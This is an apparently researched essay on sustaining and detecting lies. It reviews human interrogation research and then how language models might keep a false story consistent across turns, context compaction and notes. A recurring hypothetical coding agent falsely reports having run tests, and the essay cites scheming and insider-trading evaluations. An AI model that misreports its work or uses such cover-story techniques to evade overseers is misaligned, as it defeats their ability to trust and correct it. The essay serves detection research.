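| 24 adults, three interviews over 11 days | A staged violent event | Liars and truth-tellers repeated and left out similar shares of detail; liars added more |
| 20 pairs of adults, two interviews | Lunch together | Lying pairs agreed more; individuals were equally consistent over time |
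| 11-year-olds, two interviews a week apart | A magic show | Children who had only imagined the show were more consistent |
| 12 pairs of adults | A trip to the zoo | Lying pairs agreed more |
| Pairs aged 12 to 13 | Meeting an unknown man | Truthful pairs agreed more |
| Pairs aged 8 to 10 | A similar meeting | Truthful pairs agreed more |

The results support part of the hypothesis. Adult liars were at least as consistent as truth-tellers on most measures, but not always because truth-tellers changed their accounts more. In the 11-day experiment, which Granhag and Strömwall ran themselves, liars added more details than truth-tellers did, possibly because the truth-tellers had plenty of time to prepare and so had something closer to a script. The results for pairs of children also went against the hypothesis. Children may not realise how much matching stories matter, or may find it harder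 to agree on one and stick to it. These experiments are small, and the hypothesis is less secure because it didn't predict the exceptions and needs a different explanation for each.

Outright contradictions were rare, so a questioner who relied on them would have caught almost nobody in either experiment. Granhag and Strömwall found none in the statements they analysed from the 11-day experiment, and the 40 people in the lunch experiment made only three in total.

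Extra interviews did not help observers much either. In the 11-day experiment, observers who watched all three interrogations judged honesty no better than those who watched one. Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003) gave 120 students statements from pairs of suspects and asked them to pick out the liars. The reason students gave most often was how well the two suspects in a pair agreed, but neither this nor any other cue helped much. Students who had more statements to compare did no better.

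In the zoo experiment, a detail on which the two accounts could agree was about twice as likely to match if the pair was lying. Taken as a rough likelihood ratio, this means a match would raise a 20% suspicion of lying to 33%. Among the pairs aged 8 to 10, a match was about twice as likely if the pair was telling the truth, and would lower the same suspicion to 11%. A match is therefore weak evidence, and a listener can't tell whether it suggests lying or honesty without knowing what kind of people are telling the stories.

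Liars are less consistent in some settings. In automated tests that asked people about their own lives and recent activities, the odds of a consistent answer were nearly seven times higher for truth-tellers than for liars, and rehearsal narrowed such gaps only a little. Liars in these tests have to answer many separate questions instead of retelling one story. Interviewers can produce a similar effect by asking unexpected questions. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a thesis on these methods, concludes that liars try to keep their statements consistent unless the interviewer uses specific techniques to prevent it.

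The common belief therefore fails as a general rule. An adult who adds or drops details between two ordinary interviews is not more likely to be lying, and an unusually stable account deserves no extra trust. Inconsistency is better evidence of lying when the questions force the speaker to go beyond a prepared story, or when the account conflicts with outside evidence the interviewer initially withheld. For the same reason, a liar who passes an ordinary repeated interview has shown only a good memory for a short script. Maintaining the lie under wider questioning also requires inventing details quickly and judging what the listener knows, which repetition alone does not test.

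### Lies kept for longer

Most of these experiments use students who tell a short lie because the researcher asked them to, and who lose little if they fail. Real suspects who lie do so by choice, may face prison, and know that the interviewer disapproves. Some researchers have studied more serious lies by analysing public appeals for missing relatives. Courts later convicted about half of the speakers of killing the missing person. That research examined how the speakers behaved and what they said, but not whether their accounts stayed the same over time.

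The experiments also use short delays, commonly 48 hours and at most five weeks. Longer delays may change the comparison. Truth-tellers usually give less detail after a delay than they would have given immediately, because they have forgotten some of it. Liars give about the same amount either way, apparently because they underestimate how much an honest person would forget. After several months, a liar who remembers the script perfectly could look suspicious for remembering too much.

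None of these experiments followed someone who kept up a false identity for months, as an undercover officer does, so what happens over such periods is partly guesswork. Staying consistent should become easier in some ways, because the officer rehearses the false name by using it every day and builds up real experiences under it. The officer can answer a question about last month's dinner with a suspect by remembering what happened. Familiarity with an event helps both liars and truth-tellers give consistent accounts, according to *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, so an officer whose false identity draws on places and jobs they know well should also have less to memorise.

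Keeping track of whom one has lied to probably gets harder over time. After two days, participants in the shopping experiment could not reliably remember whom they had lied to. Over a year, an officer may have told slightly different versions to dozens of people, who can compare what they heard when the officer is not there.

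## How questioners test a cover story

Psychologists have developed tests that are harder to pass than an ordinary repeated interview, and each makes a different part of maintaining a lie harder. Unanticipated questions force the liar to invent details on the spot. The strategic use of evidence exploits the liar's ignorance of what the interviewer knows. In the verifiability approach, the interviewer asks for details that someone could check, which a liar can rarely supply safely.

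Suppose someone stole a laptop from an office on a Tuesday afternoon, and the police question a former employee. He says he was in the public library from two until five. This is false, but he has decided which newspapers he read and why he went, and a friend has agreed to say that they were there together. A man who really had been in the library would begin with much the same account.

### Questions the liar did not prepare for

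The *Unexpected question guide* from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, says that planning makes lying easier and that planned lies contain fewer signs of deceit than spontaneous ones. But the plan only helps if the liar has predicted the questions. The suspect will expect the police to ask what he did and when he left, but probably not to ask where he sat in relation to the entrance or to have him draw the layout of the reading room.

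These questions may also surprise an innocent visitor, who may have to think but can try to remember the afternoon, while the suspect has to make up an answer.

The questions must be ones an honest person could answer. Few people notice the colour of a library carpet, so failing to name it would mean little. In Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), the communication researcher Timothy Levine warns that bad questioning can make honest people nervous and uncertain. Observers may then mistake their struggle to answer for dishonesty.

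When two people lie together, each must also guess what the other will invent. The psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues, in a passage quoted on the blog of the law firm Bennett & Bennett (2009), write that investigators who have statements from several people mostly compare them, believing that consistency implies truth. That belief would have misled them in the lunch experiment by Granhag and colleagues, where lying partners gave more consistent accounts than truthful ones.

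In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij and colleagues used a similar setting but changed the questions. Pairs of people either had lunch together in a restaurant or pretended that they had, and an interviewer questioned each person alone. The interviewer began with questions that liars would expect, such as what they had done in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked about space and time, such as where they had sat in relation to the front door and who had finished eating first, and also had each person draw the restaurant's layout.

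Agreement on the expected questions did not separate the lying pairs from the truthful ones. On the unexpected questions, lying partners agreed less, and the drawings alone were enough to classify about 80% of the pairs correctly. If that rate held equally for liars and truth-tellers, a mismatch between drawings would raise a 20% probability of lying to 50%. Even if the suspect and his friend agreed on the newspapers, they probably didn't agree on which wall the windows were in.

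BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* describes a survey in which deception researchers could not agree on whether consistency separates liars from truth-tellers. Their disagreement is unsurprising, since which group is more consistent can depend on the questions asked.

The method can also work on one person. *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (Leins, 2012) found that individual liars were less consistent than truth-tellers between a drawing and a spoken account. Someone who has sat in a room can describe or draw it from the same memory, whereas a liar who has prepared only sentences has to turn them into a picture. *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers* also supports the technique. In that experiment, 40 people did five tasks in a room, while 40 liars only looked into the room through a window and then claimed to have done five tasks there. The interviewer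 paired each expected question with a less expected one, which covered the same theme but asked the person to shift viewpoint in space or time.

Other experiments have found no effect. CREST's profile *Aldert Vrij* includes a 2020 study of 122 people in which liars' and truth-tellers' drawings did not differ. Vrij and colleagues suggested this might be because they had introduced sketching as an aid to spoken recall instead of a separate task. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars planned to install a virus on a networked computer, and truth-tellers planned to install presentation software. An interviewer stopped them on the way and asked how they had planned the task. Neither human coders nor automated analysis found a difference in how plausible or detailed their answers were, although some earlier experiments on intentions had found that truth-tellers gave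 more detail.

A liar can also weaken the method by choosing a familiar setting. If the suspect and his friend have often visited the library, both can draw the reading room accurately from memory. The police would do better to ask what was different about that Tuesday, such as how busy the room was or whether anything was out of order. To check the answer, they would need to know it themselves or have a second person's account to compare.

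### Evidence the liar does not know about

Suppose a parking machine in the street outside the office recorded the suspect's number plate at 2.40 that afternoon. An honest visitor to the library round the corner might have parked there too, so the record proves little by itself. It becomes useful if the suspect doesn't know about it.

If the police mention the record at the start, he can say that he parked there and walked to the library, which is just what an innocent man might say. *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* describes this risk: early disclosure gives a guilty suspect the chance to build a story that fits the evidence. Many police interrogations nevertheless start this way, and some police manuals recommend it, according to Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*. Hartwig's doctoral thesis tested an alternative, the strategic use of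 evidence, which in the library case would go as follows:

1. Before the interview, the interviewer picks out the evidence that could incriminate the suspect and plans questions around it.
2. The interviewer asks the suspect to describe the afternoon in his own words, and reveals nothing.
3. The interviewer asks specific questions about the subject of the evidence, still without revealing it. Does he own a car? What does it look like? Did he use it on Tuesday, and where did he drive?
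4. The interviewer discloses the parking record at the end.

The order matters because each answer limits what the suspect can say next. If he has said the car stayed at home all day, he can no longer explain the record by saying he parked near the library. He could claim that someone borrowed it, but then he has to name that person, and the police can question them.

Hartwig says liars respond to the threat in two ways. When they speak freely, they avoid mentioning anything that might incriminate them. When asked directly, they must either admit something risky or deny something the interviewer may be able to prove, and guilty suspects in the experiments tended to deny it. Innocent suspects mostly told the whole story, including details that looked bad for them, and many said their innocence would show. Hartwig proposed this account of the liars' behavior after seeing the results, so it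 still needs a separate test.

The main experiment, which Hartwig and colleagues published in 2006, involved 82 police trainees. Half of them received about three hours of training in the technique, including practice on one another. The training did not cover supposed signs of lying, such as averted eyes. Each trainee then interviewed one mock suspect, who was either guilty of a staged crime or innocent. The other half had the same kind of case file but questioned their suspects however they liked.

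| Result | Trained interviewers | Untrained interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 85.4% | 56.1% |
| Guilty suspects judged truthful | 14.3% | 45.0% |
| Innocent suspects judged truthful | 85.0% | 57.1% |

These figures imply that a trained interviewer's judgment that someone was lying had a likelihood ratio of about 5.7, enough to raise the probability of a lie from 20% to 59%. An untrained interviewer's judgment would have raised it only to 24%. Liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, while truth-tellers' consistency with it didn't change. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing what the liars said. Trained interviewers also used the contradictions in their judgments, while untrained interviewers showed no clear sign of doing so.

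About 42% of the guilty suspects questioned by trained interviewers thought they had passed as truthful, three times the share who actually had. This reflects the difficulty of meeting the third demand on a maintained lie, that it fit what the listener knows, because the liar can't tell how well the story fits until the interviewer reveals the evidence.

Experience did not give police officers the same advantage. In another of Hartwig's experiments, 30 officers with an average of almost 22 years in the police interviewed mock suspects in their own way and judged 56.7% correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. Changing only the timing of disclosure had a smaller effect than the full training. When 116 observers watched interviews with 58 mock suspects, they judged 61.7% correctly if the interviewer disclosed the evidence late and 42.9% if it was disclosed early. Those observers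 could not choose the questions and had no training in what to compare, so the planned questions and the training in how to use the answers probably matter a good deal.

The trained group contained only 41 interviewers, and the suspects were playing a role. Real evidence can also be less reliable than the evidence in a staged crime. If the parking machine had misread a number plate, or an innocent man had forgotten that he drove on Tuesday, an honest account would contradict the evidence. A guilty suspect who guesses that a machine recorded the car can admit that he parked there, so that the evidence doesn't contradict his story when the interviewer discloses it later.

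### Details that someone could check

When the police have no evidence, they can see whether the suspect gives details that can be checked. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, start from the liar's dilemma that details make a story convincing, but an investigator could use a checkable detail to disprove it. The obvious solution for the liar is to give details that nobody can check.

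In *Using the verifiability of details as a test of deception*, Kleinberg, Nahari and Verschuere count a detail as verifiable if the speaker experienced it with an identifiable person, an identifiable person witnessed it, or technology recorded it. "I read by the window for an hour, and it was very quiet" contains several details, but none is verifiable. "I logged in to a library computer at quarter past two" contains a verifiable detail, because the system should have a record. So does "I asked the librarian, Mrs Evans, to find me a map", because Mrs Evans can say whether it happened.

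Coders count both kinds of detail in a statement. They often also calculate the verifiable share of the total, since a talkative person will usually give more of both. The score measures whether someone could check the details, so coders can produce it before anyone does. Checking the details is a separate and much stronger test.

In the original experiment, 38 people wrote a true or false statement about what they had done during a recent half hour. As Nahari and colleagues predicted, the liars included fewer verifiable details than the truth-tellers. Both groups included about the same number of unverifiable details, so the liars did not add extra ones to compensate.

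In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher tested whether telling suspects how the method works ruins it. They used written statements from 44 mock criminals and 43 innocent people, and told half of the participants beforehand that the investigator would consider whether the details could be checked.

The warning made truth-tellers and liars easier to tell apart. *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, by Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, recounts that among people who received it, truth-tellers gave many more verifiable details than liars. An innocent man who learns that checkable details will help him can mention his computer login and Mrs Evans. A guilty suspect given the same warning has no login to mention, and inventing one would be reckless.

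On average across experiments, truth-tellers give moderately more verifiable details than liars. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer, 2021) combined 28 comparisons and found a difference of 0.49 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). The difference in the share of details that were verifiable was also 0.49. Another meta-analysis, covering 1,532 people, found a difference of 0.42 in the number of verifiable details, and this difference depended on whether researchers had told people about the method.

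Under the same bell-curve assumption used for consistency, a test that wrongly flags 16% of honest speakers for giving too few verifiable details would flag about 31% of liars. If a questioner initially thought there was a 20% chance that a speaker was lying, a flag would raise that to about 32%, or to between 26% and 39% across the confidence interval. A flag is useful for deciding where to investigate, but it is far too weak to settle a case.

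Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer found a substantially larger difference when the statement was the suspect's alibi, which is encouraging for the library case. But the difference was smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible, and a real suspect has a very strong one. Verschuere and colleagues also called for independent replications. Researchers have many choices in how they code statements for signs of lying, and this freedom can produce false positives (*Reproducibility in lie detection research*, 2025).

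The method is hardest on honest people who were alone. Someone who read a newspaper in a corner and paid for nothing may have no witness or record. Honest people who were with someone else can do better. In one experiment, truthful pairs gave more checkable details showing they had been together when they wrote a joint statement than when they gave separate ones, but lying pairs did not.

### The dispute over making lies harder to tell

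Some interviewers have tried to expose liars by making the interview more mentally demanding, which psychologists call imposing cognitive load. If lying usually takes more effort than telling the truth, the added demand should leave a liar with too little attention to keep the story going. For example, the police might ask the suspect to describe his library visit in reverse order, from leaving the building to arriving.

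In *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of this technique with studies of two others: encouraging people to say more and asking unexpected questions. Across the studies, these three techniques, which make up the cognitive approach, correctly identified 67% of truths and 67% of lies. Total accuracy was 71% in studies that combined truths and lies. Fourteen of the studies compared the cognitive approach directly with a standard one, and the cognitive approach did better.

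Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the data and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that the meta-analysis mixed judgments by people with statistical classification. A statistical procedure can use the cut-off that best separates liars from truth-tellers in a particular sample, but an interviewer must judge one suspect without knowing that cut-off. They also found that accuracy in the comparison groups was unusually low, which made the new techniques look better, and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data. The objection about classification also applies to the 80% figure for restaurant drawings, which does not show that a police officer comparing two sketches would do as well.

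Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, looked only at human observers. Average accuracy was 60%, but correcting for bias reduced it to 55%, with a confidence interval that included chance. Observers who did not know what to look for scored 52%, while those told which cues to use scored 76%. This suggests that the techniques can create differences that people miss unless told what to look for. Mac Giolla and Luke were optimistic about further research, but they saw signs of publication bias, large differences between studies and little work on how liars might counter the methods.

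The case for load itself has weakened. Verschuere and Köbis combined 21 studies in which people answered questions while doing another task, such as mental arithmetic. People took longer to lie than to tell the truth, but the extra task reduced that difference from 1.45 to 1.28 standard deviations because it slowed the truthful answers. Honest people also need attention to remember what happened.

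*Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit* (Brimbal, Jones and Quinby, 2025) is a registered replication of two experiments on reverse-order recall that Vrij and colleagues published in 2012. Participants completed a mission and described it in two interviews, lying in one and telling the truth in the other. In each interview they told the story both forwards and backwards. Truth-tellers were more detailed and more plausible than liars, but telling the story backwards did not increase these differences. It also did not improve other people's overall accuracy in distinguishing lies from truth when they read transcripts or watched videos of the interviews.

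Vrij and Leal (2023) replied in *From imposing cognitive load to exploiting different strategies*. They questioned whether the replication's participants had been motivated enough and whether its online observers had paid attention, but conceded that the original effects were weak. They agreed that interviewers should not use reverse order to impose load, and said the same of two other methods they had tried, making people hold eye contact and having them remember a number plate. They still believe in the principle of imposing load but have had difficulty turning it into a useful technique.

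In the most successful version they describe, the interviewer questions two people together and repeatedly makes one take over the story from the other. Lying pairs waited longer before continuing and more often repeated what their partner had just said. Observers who knew to look for these signs were correct 76.7% of the time. Vrij and Leal now use reverse order as a memory aid, which helps truthful people recall more, while liars prefer to keep their stories simple.

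In *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, Neequaye (2022) reviewed 24 publications and found that researchers draw on the same set of justifications but don't use them systematically, so it is unclear which one a severe test should target. In a more recent experiment, *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, Brennan and Hutchison (2026) found no association between cognitive load and any of their measures, including how well liars evaded detection.

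Extra mental load therefore looks like a poor way to expose a cover story. The dispute is less of a problem for unanticipated questions, which can reveal missing knowledge even if the liar is not tired, but some of the evidence for them comes from the same disputed studies. The dispute barely affects the case for using withheld evidence. In the 2015 interview, Levine, one of the sharpest critics of the cognitive approach, called that method's 85% accuracy "impressive".

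### If the liar never forgot anything

A liar with perfect recall could check each new answer against all the earlier ones. A language model that can reread its whole conversation comes closer to this than any person does. Asking such a liar to tell the story backwards would be unlikely to expose the lie. Methods that measure hesitation would also be much less useful if the liar could take its time answering. For instance, in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024) had 30 people memorise a false identity and measured their delays and errors on unexpected questions. Those delays come from how people retrieve and work out answers, so a different kind of speaker may not show them.

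Unanticipated questions would be less effective against a suspect with perfect recall, but they would still have some force. If he claimed to have sat by the window, he would never put the seat by another wall in a later answer. But if the wall he described has no window, a visit to the library would expose the lie. He also wouldn't know what his friend was drawing in the next room. Comparing their answers would fail, though, if they could share notes or tended to invent the same things.

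The strategic use of evidence doesn't rely on the suspect forgetting anything. He denies using his car because he doesn't know about the parking record, and remembering his own statements perfectly wouldn't tell him about it. The verifiability approach is similar once someone checks the details, since a good memory can't create a computer login from that Tuesday. Counting checkable details without checking them is less secure, because a bold liar could invent some and hope nobody followed them up. He could also have a friend use his library card to create a real record of a visit he never made.

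An ordinary suspect who contradicts the parking record can say he forgot where he left the car, and the police may have to accept that honest people forget such things. A speaker known to remember everything could not use this common defence.

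## How a language model carries a false story through a conversation

A language model can reread the conversation before each reply, but it may have no other record of its story. If the coding agent has told the programmer that the tests took forty minutes, it has to find that claim in the text every time it replies. If the text leaves out part of the story, the agent has to work that part out again.

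### What the model has at each turn

Suppose the programmer now asks which tests failed at first. The agent replies in four steps:

1. The software running the model assembles the context. Besides the instructions, the conversation and the command results, this may include the model's earlier private reasoning and any notes the agent saved.
2. If the model reasons before answering, it writes this reasoning first. It does so one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the context and its weights to score every token that could come next. The software selects one, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text.
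3. The model writes the visible reply in the same way, with the new reasoning now in front of it.
4. The reply joins the conversation, and the software either keeps the reasoning for the next turn or drops it.

The model's weights stay the same throughout the conversation. They supply general knowledge, such as how long test suites usually take, but nothing about this particular story. Shkolnikov points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the text so far therefore determines the model's state. This means the model cannot be concealing different things in two conversations with identical text.

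Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares the context to working memory. Some Claude models can take in a million tokens, about the length of several novels, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows. A model can therefore overlook an earlier statement that is still in its context.

### When part of the record disappears

Whether private reasoning lasts beyond one turn depends on the model. By default, OpenAI shows reasoning from earlier turns to GPT-5.6 models but not to models released before them. Anthropic keeps it by default for Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards. But if a developer switches a conversation to a Claude model that cannot read the previous model's reasoning, the new model answers without it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*.

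Suppose the agent had reasoned that it never ran the tests, that forty minutes sounded plausible, and that it should avoid mentioning a log. If the software drops this reasoning, the agent keeps the claim but loses the plan behind it. It can still discover that the claim is false, because its list of commands contains no test run. It then has to decide again whether to lie, and may admit the truth or promise a log that doesn't exist.

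Shortening the context can remove the list of commands as well. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a process in which Claude summarises a long conversation and the software drops all the messages before the summary. If the summary records that the agent falsely claimed to have run the tests, the agent can continue the lie. If it records only that the tests passed in forty minutes, the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. It will probably repeat the claim, but as a mistake rather than a lie, because it would now give the same answer even with no reason to deceive. OpenAI's version carries forward important information and reasoning in a form that people cannot read, so a developer could not inspect it to see whether it recorded the claim as false.

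A new session starts without the story unless something carries it over. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes stored conversations that a developer can continue in later sessions or on other devices. Agents can also keep notes in files. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets them save important material this way before the context is shortened. Notes would help a model keep up a lie for months, but they would also give an investigator a written record of it.

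### A secret that may not exist

The conversation contains only the parts of a cover story that the model has already told or written in its reasoning. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot makes up answers that fit its earlier ones, and many objects may still fit when the person gives up and asks what it was.

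Many chat programs let the user regenerate the last reply. Shanahan and colleagues note that the chatbot then sometimes names a different object that also fits all its answers. This could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start. They add that the model could easily avoid the problem by recording its choice in a private monologue.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simpler game. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was one particular number. They repeated this 200 times for each number, starting afresh each time. If a model really chooses a number, its chances of saying "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. For seven models the total was 0, because they denied every number. One version of GPT-4o came close, at 1.085, but its total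 was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the match was probably luck. Models that did say "yes" mostly said it to the number 7.

These models are now old, but two papers from 2026 support the same explanation with newer ones. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that a model with only the public conversation cannot reliably keep a secret word. Suppose a game of hangman has reached "_ a _ e", so the word could be "cake" or "game", and the player guesses the letter K. The correct answer is yes if the host chose "cake" and no if the host chose "game". The public conversation is the same in both cases, so a model that has only that conversation must have the same probability of answering yes whichever word it supposedly chose.

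The proof has a gap because it assumes that the same conversation could conceal either word. A model that always chose "cake" after the same opening could work out the word again at every turn and play without a mistake. A lying model could do the same with details that its weights make it likely to invent every time.

Baldelli and colleagues also had four open-weight models play 50 games each. After four turns, they made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about that word and other words that fitted. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had named, rejected the rest and had not already given the word away. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they could not see their earlier reasoning, and in 82% to 98% when they kept all of it. A short private note, rewritten at each turn, worked about as well and took up roughly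 a tenth of the space.

Shkolnikov asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the context stated which option was the secret, however, both models put about 99.9% of their probability on it. An earlier paper, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), describes a guessing game in which a model's reported choice drifted during the conversation, and treats the drift as a change in the model's internal belief. But the drift almost vanished in Shkolnikov's version once the context contained a choice, so the model in the original game had probably never made one.

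The newest models keep their earlier reasoning by default, so they should be able to hold a secret if they write it down while reasoning. If the coding agent that claimed forty minutes didn't write down which tests failed first, it has probably not settled that detail. A human liar leaves similar gaps in a story, but a suspect remembers being asked about one by a police interviewer. A developer can make several copies of the conversation as it stood just before the question and ask it in each, and the model won't know that it has answered before. The answers should agree if they came from a log in the context, but they may differ if the agent invented them, unless the model tends to invent the same thing every time.

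### What rereading does not solve

In the shopping experiment, human liars forgot which items they had lied about and whom they had told. A language model has a transcript of what it said and to whom, but the transcript doesn't always show which statements were false. The model also still has to work out what its answers imply together, as Burley's respondent had to.

Huang and colleagues tested this with a longer guessing game. The model thought of an object and answered up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The game ended if the answers ruled out every object on a list of 60. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. It still did so in 145 when the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. Most of the failures therefore remained when the model didn't have to hold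 a hidden object in mind. Ordinary mistakes in making the comparisons probably mattered more, although the researchers conclude that holding the object in mind is the main difficulty.

The timing of the failures partly fits the pair model. If the risk per answer were constant, failures would be most common at the first question. GPT-4o's were most common between the 30th and 40th, which suggests that the risk grew as answers accumulated, as in the pair model. But a pair model with that peak would leave almost no games intact after 250 questions, and 27 were still intact. Repetition may explain this, since the game had only about 120 different questions and repeating an old answer cannot create a new conflict.

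A lying model must also hold back the true answer, which may be in the same text it rereads to keep its story consistent. In a second game, Baldelli and colleagues had each of four models play a patient with a hidden illness, and one model often revealed it. The researchers suggest that safety training had made that model too open, but they did not test this. Random selection of tokens could also expose a lie. If a model gives the true answer a 2% chance, it will tell the truth about once in every 50 replies.

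Rereading also cannot reveal outside records the agent has never seen, such as a server log, just as perfect recall could not have revealed the parking record to the suspect.

### Losing track over many turns

Models often do worse when information arrives over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took tasks that models could usually solve from one message and split the instructions across several. One task is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the model is first asked only how long before he'll be ready for a snowball fight, and it gets the numbers in later messages.

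Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance dropped by 39% on average. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. Models often guessed the missing details, offered a solution too early and then relied on it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that performance on such maths problems partly recovered when researchers removed the model's own earlier replies from the context.

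This tendency could help or hurt a liar. A model that builds on its earlier answers should easily keep saying "forty minutes", and may seem to be doubling down even when it isn't concealing anything. It should have more trouble revising the story when the programmer mentions new evidence.

Newer models still lose accuracy, though much less in some tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models with a simulated user who revealed details gradually, changed some of them and switched between related tasks, making six changes in all. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved from a single message, then the percentage solved after the six changes.

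| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |

GPT-5.1's zero in software repair is misleading because the model often ran out of permitted commands before finishing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little on the same tasks, but there were only 50 of them. All four models lost about the same amount in school maths, even though the problems themselves were easy for them. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series, so these figures do not describe its best current models.

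Changing a program without breaking what already works is closer to maintaining a lie, because each new answer in a lie must also stay consistent with the earlier ones. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programs over eight rounds of requests. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behavior that had been correct, and later rounds rarely restored it. Strong models' performance can also drop more than weak models'. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, although the follow-up questions may have been harder.

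Models can also drift away from an assigned persona, which matters if the lie is a false identity. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) introduced an early test of this. A chatbot receives an instruction such as "Always reply in French", has a conversation, and then answers a question. A program scores how well the answer still follows the instruction.

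*ContextEcho* (2026) applies a similar idea to long coding sessions, using 23 models from ten organisations. Some models drifted substantially from their usual assistant persona, mostly in tone and in how they described themselves, and shortening the context did not reliably reset them. But many were continuing another model's sessions, and they might drift less in their own. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift in the internal activity of three older models and found it consistently in therapy-like conversations and conversations about the philosophy of AI. A false identity might therefore be harder to maintain on some subjects than on others. However, these studies measured drift from a model's normal persona and did not involve questioning a model that was lying.

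### Three causes of the same contradiction

Suppose the agent says that the tests took forty minutes and later says they took twenty-five. It may have lied about running them at all, and failed to keep its second made-up figure consistent with the first.

The model may instead have run the tests and made an ordinary error, either because it misread the log or because the software selected an unlikely token. Shkolnikov had models answer yes-or-no questions about a log they had just read. In the minority of cases where the settings allowed the software to select the false answer, about one reply in five was false, and this happened even when the model gave the true answer a higher probability.

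The agent may also have been playing a role without treating it as a commitment. If the programmer had asked for an example of a good status report, the agent could have supplied a suitable number each time with no actual test run in mind. Similarly, a chatbot that names two different objects in a game of twenty questions was speaking as a player who had chosen an object, though it had not chosen one. This third cause makes contradictions weaker evidence of lying in models than they would otherwise be, because a model can contradict itself this way without hiding anything.

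A developer can start to tell an error, a role and a lie apart by checking the context. A log that shows forty minutes suggests an error, and a request for an example suggests a role. A lie is more likely if the agent presented its report as fact but the context shows no test run.

Asking the same question in several copies of the conversation gives further evidence of why a model said something false. Shanahan and colleagues expect the answers to vary widely if the model is making things up, and to stay much the same if it is sincerely repeating something false. For example, a model trained before the 2022 football World Cup might name France as the champions every time. A deceptive model may also give the same answer every time, so Shanahan and colleagues suggest changing what the listener knows. In their example, a dishonest car seller meets one buyer who knows the car's mileage but not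 its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. The seller has to lie to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know, and one person who plays both buyers can compare the answers.

Shkolnikov ran a test of this kind using a fictional trading agent that had acted on inside information. The preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the agent's manager did not already know about it than when the manager did. Ordinary error would not explain that difference, but it depended heavily on wording. When the questions were phrased negatively, it shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen.

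Asking the agent why it changed its answer is less useful. In Shkolnikov's secret-choice experiment, the models gave reasons for choices that had been made at random.

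## How well models keep up lies under questioning and over long tasks

Tests of lying in language models can measure at least three things. Suppose the coding agent falsely tells the programmer that the tests passed. Willingness to lie is how often the agent makes a false claim like this. Refusal to confess is how often it stands by the claim when the programmer asks whether it is true. Coherence is how well its answers about the run time, the failures and the log agree with one another and with the record. Keeping up a lie depends heavily on coherence, but most tests of lying measure willingness and refusal because they are easier to count.

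The early tests were also short. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn simulated insider trading, and in December 2024 Apollo Research tested several models for scheming. Both teams later asked the models what they had hidden, so they measured refusal to confess as well as willingness to lie. *LH-Deception* notes that the trading scenario lasted only a few turns, and that Apollo's models schemed towards a single, contained objective.

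### Standing by a false answer

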